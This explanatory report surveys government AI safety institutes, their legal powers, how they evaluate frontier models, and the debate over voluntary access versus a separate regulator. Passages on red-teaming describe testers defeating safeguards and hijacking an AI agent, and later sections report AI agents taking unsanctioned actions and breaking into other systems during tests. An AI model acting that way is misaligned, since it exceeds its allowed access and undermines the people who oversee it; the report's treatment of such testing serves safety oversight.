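# Government AI safety bodies: their powers, what they study and who has a say

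## What government AI safety bodies are and what the law lets them do

An AI safety body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models or studies the risks they pose. The first two were the AI safety institutes that the United Kingdom and the United States announced in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or something close to it. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counted ten countries besides Britain. Most of these bodies are small groups of technical specialists inside or beside a ministry. They run tests, publish research, draft guidance and brief ministers. Outside the European Union, they generally have no way to compel AI companies to do anything.

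### The knowledge gap of 2023

In early 2023, most of the people who knew what a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) could do worked for the company that had trained it. Araujo and colleagues recount that safety testing had only begun to grow quickly as a field in late 2022 and early 2023, inside the companies and at a few nonprofit research groups. A minister who wanted to know whether a new model could help an amateur break into a hospital network or grow a pathogen mostly had to rely on what the developer said.

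The British government responded in April 2023 with a Foundation Model Taskforce. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The governments at the summit signed a declaration that also said the risks of the most advanced models were hard to predict, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, because nobody fully understood what the models could do. The United States announced its institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. These three institutes are the "first wave" in the title of the 2024 study.

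Their main tool is evaluation, in which testers give a model a set of tasks and record what it can do and how it behaves. By May 2024 the British institute had examined whether models could assist a cyber-attack, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round the safeguards. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model, so only the developer can supply the model for testing. Much of the argument about powers concerns this dependence on developers. Japan's institute, by contrast, said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on evaluations from partner institutes abroad.

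The UK and US bodies have both changed names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US center began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That change followed an executive order of September 29, 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the new name on October 12.

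### Which of the original traits survive

Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government institutions with no regulatory powers and a clear mandate to work on the safety of advanced AI, but no general responsibility for AI policy. The researchers see the lack of regulatory powers partly as an advantage. An agency that imposes penalties needs procedures to guarantee fairness and attracts political fights, and an institute without those burdens could stay small, hire well and move quickly.

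Three years after Bletchley, the bodies are still technical, though the two older ones are now closer to political leaders. On July 22, 2026, the UK institute moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the Prime Minister was breaking up, to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that the institute gained a vice-chair in September, Jade Leung, who is also security adviser to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce. In the United States, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center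 had no permanent leader at the time.

The mandate has changed more, at least in America. The *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still has the task of evaluating capabilities that could threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the priorities. But its listed tasks also cover international competition in AI and hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. They even extend to trade diplomacy, since the center is meant to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

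The third trait has barely changed. The UK institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in mid-November 2026, and the country still had no general AI statute in September, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Both remarks appear in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent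 and offered them the institute's help with testing, without announcing any requirement that they accept it.

### A ladder of powers

People who agree that a safety body should have more powers may have quite different powers in mind, ranging roughly from weak to strong.

1. Receive what developers offer. The company decides which model the body sees, when, and for how long. The UK institute and the US center both work this way. The center's agreements with developers, which it extended and renegotiated in May 2026, let it test models before and after release, according to NIST, but they are voluntary agreements.
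2. Demand information. The law obliges a developer to hand over documents, such as its own test results or reports of accidents and near misses.
3. Demand access to the model. The body's own staff can run their own tests, whether or not the developer likes the timing.
4. Publish findings. The body can tell the public what it found without the developer's consent.
5. Order changes. The developer has to repair a safeguard, say, or pay for an independent check of its safety claims.
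6. Block release. The body can delay or forbid the launch of a model or suspend a service already running. In the strongest version it can also halt training.
7. Fine. The company pays for breaking a rule or ignoring an order.

This order is only rough. Fines rank highest because they take a company's money, but in practice most of the other powers depend on them. A demand for documents that carries no penalty has little more force than a request. Higher powers also depend on lower ones. A regulator that could block a release but couldn't examine the model would have to rely on the developer's own account, as ministers did before 2023.

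A government body needs no special law to put a report on its website, but it does need the freedom to do so. The US center stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. A body that relies on companies' goodwill also has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, since it depends on the same companies for the next model.

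Institutes without legal powers still have some leverage. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked tougher rules later. In August 2026, Narayan said that the UK would consider regulation to force testing before release if it needed to, as quoted in ITPro's *Reports*. People who know the institutes well disagree about how well an implied threat works in place of a legal duty.

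In November 2026 the House of Commons committee that covers business and science identified ten weaknesses in Britain's AI safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists them, and they include no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt unsafe development. The committee recommended giving the new powers to a separate regulator, with the AI Security Institute supplying technical evidence.

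### Statutory footing is something else

Debates about these bodies often confuse statutory footing with regulatory power. A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it, and regulatory power when it can impose binding requirements on companies and penalise breaches. A call to "put the institute on a statutory footing" may mean either or both. The difference matters to developers because the institute can penalise them for ignoring its requirements only if it has regulatory power.

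South Korea's government set up an AI safety institute in November 2024, before the country had any AI law. Its AI Basic Act came into force on January 22, 2026, and began with a grace period of a year (Chung, 2026). Article 12 of the Act is headed "AI Safety Institute" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), and the OECD describes the Act as the institute's legal basis. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the institute's tasks are to research and analyse safety risks and to cooperate with others, but nothing in that description gives it power to compel companies.

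Establishing a safety body by statute mainly makes it more permanent. The British Prime Minister could move the UK institute to another department, and abolish its old department, without a vote on the institute's future. An American commerce secretary could rename the US center and rewrite its instructions in a press statement. A government normally has to go back to the legislature to abolish a body established by statute. That takes time and happens in public. But a body provided for in statute may still not be set up. The Korean act also provided for an AI Policy Center to support policy development, and Stimson Center found that the government had yet to establish it.

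If Parliament adopted the select committee's plan, Britain would have a regulator with strong legal powers alongside an institute that might still exist only by ministerial decision. Whether that mattered would depend on how much the regulator relied on the institute's tests.

### Ten jurisdictions compared

The table describes government AI safety bodies and their powers in ten places. "Executive decision" means that a government created the body by announcement or administrative act, without passing a law to establish it. The last column gives the date for which each row's description of powers is current. Several of the smaller institutes are new and may have changed since then.

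| Jurisdiction and body | Founded | Host | Legal basis | Strongest power over companies | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | 2023 | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Executive decision | Receives models that developers offer | November 2026 |
| US: CAISSI | 2023 | Department of Commerce, within NIST | Executive decision | Receives models that developers offer | November 2026 |
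| EU: AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | EU AI Act | Fines | August 2026 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its Information-technology Promotion Agency | Executive decision | None; surveys, evaluation methods and standards | October 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | None; research and analysis | January 2026 |
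| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Executive decision | None; research and evaluation | November 2024 |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | 2022; safety institute since 2024 | Nanyang Technological University, with funding from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and National Research Foundation | Executive decision | None; research | October 2024 |
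| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Executive decision | Voluntary cooperation, on the British model | August 2026 |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Executive decision | None; research through partner institutions | January 2025 |
| China: AI Safety Network | By 2024 | None; a network of organisations with weak government links | None | None | October 2024 |

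Unlike the other bodies in the table, the EU's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into many products. It also has a unit that does the kind of safety work the institutes do elsewhere. Araujo and colleagues therefore left it out of their first wave, although it represents the EU alongside the institutes at international meetings. They were also reluctant to count the Chinese network as an equivalent body, because they found little sign that the government was involved or that the network did work its members would not have done anyway.

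Bodies without powers rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, and the table doesn't show which ones get it. In August 2026 Narayan said that only Britain and the United States saw frontier models before release. If he is right, most of the institutes in the table lack even voluntary access to unreleased models. They can test models already on the market, or rely on what Britain and the United States choose to share.

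A government that builds or rebuilds one of these bodies has three questions to settle. The first is whether the body should hold any of the stronger powers itself, advise a regulator that does, or continue to work by agreement. The second is who decides whether it studies only dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, or also AI's effects on jobs, public services and the wider economy. The third is whether workers' representatives, chosen by trade unions or employees, should help direct that research alongside officials, scientists and the companies.

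## The case for an expert institute that relies on voluntary access

Supporters of the voluntary model want a government body whose staff understand frontier models nearly as well as the people who build them. They argue that it would learn more and hire better people if it had no power over the companies. Much of their case depends on what developers already share and how they use the evaluation results.

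### From the agreement to the published result

An evaluation begins with an agreement between the institute and the company. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2025), the company gives the UK institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models for 36 months. The terms are "voluntary, not legally binding", so the government could not sue if the company stopped providing access. Writing for Google DeepMind, Isaac and Larter (2025) explain in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that the company had let the institute test its most capable models since November 2023. The new partnership added joint research using the company's data and ideas.

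The US center signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were then unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell how many models the evaluations covered. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

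The developer then gives testers access to the model, often with its protections reduced or removed. A member of the public who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon may encounter several of these protections: a model trained to refuse, separate programs that scan questions and answers, and a system that bans suspicious accounts. Testers need to be able to switch some of them off, because otherwise they may not be able to tell whether a poor result means the model lacks the knowledge or only that it declined to answer.

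OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the British testers: versions of its models without certain guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with records of known vulnerabilities.

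*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes three tiers of testing that the institute has piloted. The first consists of automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, specialists spend another week or two testing the model by hand. The deepest tier takes several weeks. It includes full red-teaming, in which experts attack the model as an adversary would, and sometimes an uplift study, which measures whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. If a developer hands over a model ten days before launch, the deepest tests can't be finished until after release.

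The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are an example of what such an institute can produce. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 and held it back from the public because of its hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in breaking into a computer system to retrieve a hidden marker. No model could complete exercises of that difficulty before April 2025. The testers also had the model attack a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack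 small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

Developers hear about weaknesses in private and decide what to do about them. Between May and August 2025, staff from OpenAI and the UK institute met roughly weekly, and OpenAI worked through more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In July the US center examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and found two flaws. The center's staff first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got an attack that worked about half the time. It could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic redesigned the structure of one safeguard after government testers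 defeated it, instead of patching the single hole.

These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include. NIST has since cited them as examples of concrete improvements that followed from the center's work. The UK institute also has its own measurement. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. It is hard to say how much of that the institute can take credit for. OpenAI alone reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards, and other outside partners were also involved. The institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

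The public sees only part of this. The institute, writing under its original name (AI Safety Institute, 2024), said it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes a selection of results, with restrictions on commercial and security-sensitive material. Some of the reports are substantial, such as the British and American bodies' joint technical assessment of an OpenAI model, summarised in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. But when an MP asked in January 2026 whether four named companies had given the institute early access to their latest models, AI minister Narayan declined in a written answer to give a "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By April he was willing to say that the institute had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

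### Candour without penalties

One argument for voluntary access is that enforcement deters candour. Suppose a company's engineers know of four ways to get round a safeguard and have closed two of them. They gain by telling outside testers about all four, because the testers can then look for a fifth. If the same testers could fine the company, its lawyers would have good reason to read every document first and release only what the law required. The government would have more formal access but might learn less.

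A British minister made nearly this argument in the House of Lords on June 16, 2026. She said that developers respected the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), part of the official record of Parliament. The material that OpenAI and Anthropic shared partly supports her claim, because it included unfinished safeguards and lists of known weaknesses, which a company would hesitate to show an inspector.

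But the companies had other reasons to be open, including access to skilled testing that they would struggle to buy. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announces the company's agreements with both bodies, describes the necessary national security expertise as "uniquely held" by such institutions and the agencies they work with. The implied threat of legislation may also have influenced the companies. Nobody has compared what one developer tells an advisory body with what it tells an enforcement agency about the same model, so the size of any deterrent effect is unknown.

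The argument is also stronger for engineers' half-formed worries than for access to finished models. A law can define access to a finished model fairly precisely, and a company that withholds the model has plainly broken it, but it is much harder to write a law that makes engineers volunteer their worries. Even under the voluntary system, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and create the leading models, the New York Times reported in May 2026.

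A further difficulty is that the institute already talks to people who have powers. Narayan told a committee of MPs and peers that it often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, to help Ofcom use its powers well, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. It also works with the national security agencies. If developers stay candid despite this, keeping testing and punishment in separate organisations may be enough to protect candour. But if they would stop being candid once the institute's findings could lead to a fine, a regulator that relied on the institute would have the same problem as an institute with its own powers.

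### Methods that change faster than law

Mythos is also the best recent example for people who doubt that legislation could keep up with AI. In April 2026 the model failed to finish the institute's second simulated attack, which centres on the systems that control industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step company network simulation in 6 of 10. The institute had already said it would need harder simulations with active defences, because undefended ones would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

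Its forecasts went out of date just as quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI models were doubling every eight months. It cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and the newest models then beat that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A statute that named particular tests, or set a particular score as the danger line, would have needed amending within months. The US center's agreements avoid this problem because the two sides drafted them to be flexible.

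This is a good reason to keep test procedures out of legislation, but a weaker reason to have no legislation, since a parliament can require companies to provide access and let the specialists choose the tests.

Supporters of the voluntary model have a stronger argument based on the limits of the tests. The institute judged the science too young to certify that a system is safe. In *Our First Year*, its first director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that its evaluations are not "government safety certificates". An official who can block a release needs a standard to apply. If nobody can say what score makes a model safe enough, the official may block harmless models or approve dangerous ones with the state's authority. Under the voluntary system, the government at least does not promise that a model is safe. But the uncertainty remains, because the developer, which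 has a commercial interest in releasing the model, must make the same decision with the same immature tests.

### Hiring scientists

The quality of a testing body's work depends on the people who run the tests, and AI companies pay those people extraordinary sums. According to The New York Times, staff at the UK institute below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Some called it a "tour of duty". The institute had roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Ilott and Leung described it as a "start-up in government". Supporters think the same people would be far less keen to join an inspectorate, where they would spend their time on case files and appeals.

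The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. On its recruitment page, the AI Security Institute offers £66 million of funding a year, priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, early access to leading models and the backing of the Prime Minister's office. Legal powers might reduce the access if companies became more guarded, but they would not take away the rest. The institute's own leaders did not seem worried in 2024, when the government was planning to give it a statutory footing. Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan, which never became law, as a step towards the "power and independence" the institute needed.

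American supporters have also wanted a more permanent institute that isn't a regulator. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) proposes that Congress establish the US center in statute and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan experts, while companies continue to submit their models voluntarily. The precedent is NIST's facial recognition program, which since 2017 has tested algorithms that developers choose to submit and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Buyers can compare the products, which gives developers a commercial reason to improve. But this incentive depends on publishing the rankings, and much of what a safety institute finds is too sensitive to publish.

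### Advice that reaches the Prime Minister

An institute without statutory powers can still have considerable influence if ministers listen to it. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Two days later, two ministers warned British businesses in an open letter that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). No regulator had to open a case first, and the businesses could improve their defences whether or not Anthropic changed anything.

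The clearest example is a letter about the pace of AI development that the institute sent Andy Burnham the weekend before his first appearance at the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons committees. He read parts of it to the MPs on November 30. The institute told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The institute was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement, but it believed that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that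 current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day. 10 Downing Street announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, with the Prime Minister in the chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He proposed four guardrails for it:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
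- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute is to publish details of possible international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

This is remarkable access for a body with no statutory basis, but it depends heavily on who is Prime Minister. Burnham told the same committee that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and a less interested successor could ignore the next letter. His guardrails also raise a problem for the voluntary model, because independent experts can check a developer's work only if the developer gives them access, and Burnham has so far only asked companies to cooperate.

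### When the company says no

The main objection to voluntary access is that a company may decline to take part, and even if it does take part, nobody has to act on the findings. Critics say both have happened. In September 2026 Anthropic kept a new model from the institute's pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that this excluded the testers from the period when safeguards could still change before launch. In the June debate in the Lords, a peer said that the institute had found ways round the guardrails of Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, including weaknesses that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic had released the model anyway, and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches.

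The minister answered that the institute had tested both models, and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves. She added that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI risks in their own sectors. This answer is reasonable for a bank worried about hackers, because the bank can strengthen its own systems. It is much less convincing when a model could give instructions for making a weapon, because the potential victims have no comparable defence and the obvious remedy is for the developer to fix the model before release.

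Supporters can reply that an institute may not need the power to block a model if another part of government can act on its findings under some other law. In the same debate another peer said that, as he understood it, the US government had just used existing legislation to cut off access to the Anthropic models because of security flaws. The minister confirmed that the models were unavailable worldwide. But a voluntary system backed by such a law would still rely on compulsion, and Britain would need to have the law ready.

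Narayan told the Reuters reporter Sandle, in an interview published on August 3, 2026, that Britain would look at regulation if voluntary testing was no longer enough to protect the public. He said he was interested in outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had got out of control or broken into other companies' systems during testing. The institute had seen similar behaviour itself, recording 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs in late July, though no resulting harm in the real world, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

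Narayan evidently did not think these incidents met his condition, and he did not say what would. That leaves companies guessing how much they can refuse before ministers legislate. The uncertainty may encourage some to cooperate, but a company that doubts the government will ever legislate has little reason to worry.

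## The case for a separate regulator advised by the institute

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted Parliament to legislate without waiting for voluntary testing to fail. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, the committee accepted much of the case for a voluntary institute. It called the institute's work invaluable and credited voluntary cooperation and skilled staff with making it possible. But it wanted a separate regulator beside the institute because cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, accident reports from companies, or action when the institute and the developer disagree about a model's safety.

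### Who would do what

Under the committee's plan, ministers decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute gives them technical evidence, and the regulator enforces the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service if the company can't control its risks.

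The committee gives ministers the first decision because they answer to Parliament. Testers can estimate how much a model would help someone break into a hospital's network, but no test shows how much of that help a country should tolerate in exchange for the model's benefits. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), specialists disagree about the risks, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Companies assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but at present they set their own thresholds, which differ, and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

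Suppose ministers have ruled that no model on general sale may help an unskilled person attack a hospital. A developer submits evidence that its safeguards prevent this, and an independent evaluator checks the evidence. Then the institute's staff find a way round the safeguards in an afternoon. Today they would tell the developer, which would decide whether to launch. Under the committee's plan, the regulator could hold back the launch until the developer fixed the safeguards. If the model's abilities later changed significantly, the developer would have to repeat the assessment.

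The table groups the ten gaps that the committee found in Britain's safeguards by the missing power.

| Missing power | Gaps the committee found | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Ministers set them and answer to Parliament |
| Demand information | No mandatory incident reporting; weak protection for whistleblowers | Compulsory reporting and protected channels for staff |
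| Examine models and check claims | No statutory access to models; no independent verification; no required safety evidence before release | Developers of designated high-risk systems prove their claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| Restrict or stop | Weak controls on training, containment and internal use; no power to halt deployment; weak safeguards for irreversible releases | A regulator can pause, delay, prohibit or suspend |
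| Make companies answer for harm | Inadequate liability and redress | Clear responsibility across the supply chain and routes to redress |

The institute's main concern is access to models, but that is only one of the ten gaps. If Parliament gave the institute a right to test every frontier model and did nothing else, ministers would be better informed but still could not stop a launch.

The gap over irreversible releases is the hardest for a British regulator to close. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download the files that make it work, and no later order can recall the copies, so a regulator has to act before release. But companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and the committee was particularly concerned about cheap open-weight models from Chinese developers. The regulator could suspend a service sold in Britain, but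 it could do little about files posted abroad. The committee therefore wants an international convention, though it does not want ministers to delay domestic safeguards while they negotiate one.

### Two earlier designs

The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose policy lead later criticised Narayan's announcement, had called for legal powers in May 2024. Its researchers, who had spoken to dozens of people working on AI evaluations, doubted that testing a model by itself could show whether it was safe. *Safety first?* (2024) contrasts models with drugs and car engines, whose testers know fairly well how people will use them. A general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products, and a small change to one of them can override the model's safeguards. A company could even show testers one version and sell another.

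The researchers wanted the UK institute to work with the regulators of particular sectors and test products where people use them. They also wanted a law requiring companies to hand over models, training data and documents, including estimates of energy and water use and information about labour practices. Both the institute and the sector regulators could block unsafe releases under this proposal. By July 2026 the organisation's position was much closer to the committee's plan. It was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

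Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, were more concerned with the few companies that build the most advanced models. Working at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, they proposed a flexible regulator that would hold these companies to general principles and let them choose how to comply. The companies would have three duties:

- They must not impose intolerable risks on society when they develop or release a model.
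- They must protect the model from theft.
- They must give relevant information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on the model.

The rules might apply to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or to models within a factor of ten of the largest at the time. Ritchie and colleagues expected the regulator to adjust this threshold and add other measures, because a model can also become more capable by doing more computation when it answers a question. Keeping the principles in force while the regulator changes the details partly answers the worry that legislation can't keep pace with AI. But it also gives the regulator wide discretion, and developers would have to guess what it considers intolerable until it has decided a few cases.

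The 2024 proposal is better at catching a dangerous product built on a fairly harmless model. The 2025 proposal deals with a dangerous model once, at its source, so the hospitals and banks that use it don't each have to find the problem. Parliament could adopt both. Ritchie and colleagues point out that medicines are already regulated this way, in that a manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe enough to sell and doctors still have to prescribe it properly.

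They also suggested keeping the institute separate, on the model of the National Cyber Security Centre, and having it inform an independent regulator. Giving the institute enforcement powers might damage its working relationship with AI companies, especially if the Trump administration treated British regulation of American models as overreach. A separate regulator could handle such disputes while the institute went on testing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends an independent technical institute that does not regulate.

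But separation only works if another body has the powers that the institute lacks. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, rejects the view that the institute's advice is already enough protection.

### An investigator with nothing to defend

The main argument for separation is that it would make investigations more honest. If an agency lets a company release a model that later causes harm, investigators have to ask whether the agency set the wrong limit or missed a warning. When they work for the same agency, a frank answer can embarrass their managers. Even without lying, they may ask a narrower question or put more of the blame on the user.

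Enforcement can also bias the findings in the other direction, because an agency building a case against a company has a reason to read an ambiguous result as a violation. An institute that neither set the limit nor enforces it has less to gain from either finding.

The United States has two well-known precedents, both involving laws passed in 1974. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear power industry and regulating its safety. Critics came to think that the commission's enthusiasm for nuclear power was weakening its regulation. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, engineers from commission-funded laboratories questioned the evidence that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and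 moved reactor development to another agency.

This precedent only partly supports the committee's plan, because Congress separated regulation from promotion but kept regulation and technical research together. The 1974 act gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office so that it would not have to rely entirely on the agency that was developing reactors. The nuclear case gives Britain a reason to keep an AI regulator away from ministers who are trying to expand the industry. The Prime Minister's new Cabinet committee, for example, is meant to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", according to 10 Downing Street. The case gives much less reason to keep scientists out of the regulator. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission also found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, so the split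 had not changed attitudes at once.

Aviation comes closer to what the committee has in mind. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules and certifies aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but can't order them. When the board began work in 1967, it belonged to the Department of Transportation, as the FAA did. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took it out of the department. Congress reasoned that the board might have to criticise other agencies and their officials, and could do this properly only if it was independent of them.

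The history of the DC-10 airliner shows that a separate investigator can find a danger in time but lack the power to make the regulator act. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The FAA let the manufacturer handle the door through a voluntary programme instead of ordering the work. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. US law now gives the Transportation Department 90 days to answer each of the board's recommendations and requires it to explain any refusal. Parliament could impose a similar duty on an AI regulator, but 90 days would be far too long when a company is about to release a model.

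The comparison is weak on timing, because the board mostly arrives after an accident, while the AI Security Institute does much of its most valuable work before release. If the regulator allowed a launch based on the institute's tests and the model then caused harm, the institute would have its own work to defend, much like an investigator inside the regulator. The committee's plan could reduce this problem by having other independent evaluators verify developers' claims, leaving the institute freer to investigate failures. But the regulator would still need enough specialists of its own to judge competing evidence, as the FAA does when it certifies an aircraft.

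### What two bodies cost

Those specialists are expensive and scarce. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and it thought regulating AI might cost more because of salaries and computing power. The UK institute advertises funding of £66 million a year, so two separate bodies could cost more than twice as much as the present one. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that industry might pay through fees or levies, as pharmaceutical and financial companies do. Even with enough money, the UK institute and the regulator would still compete for the same few people.

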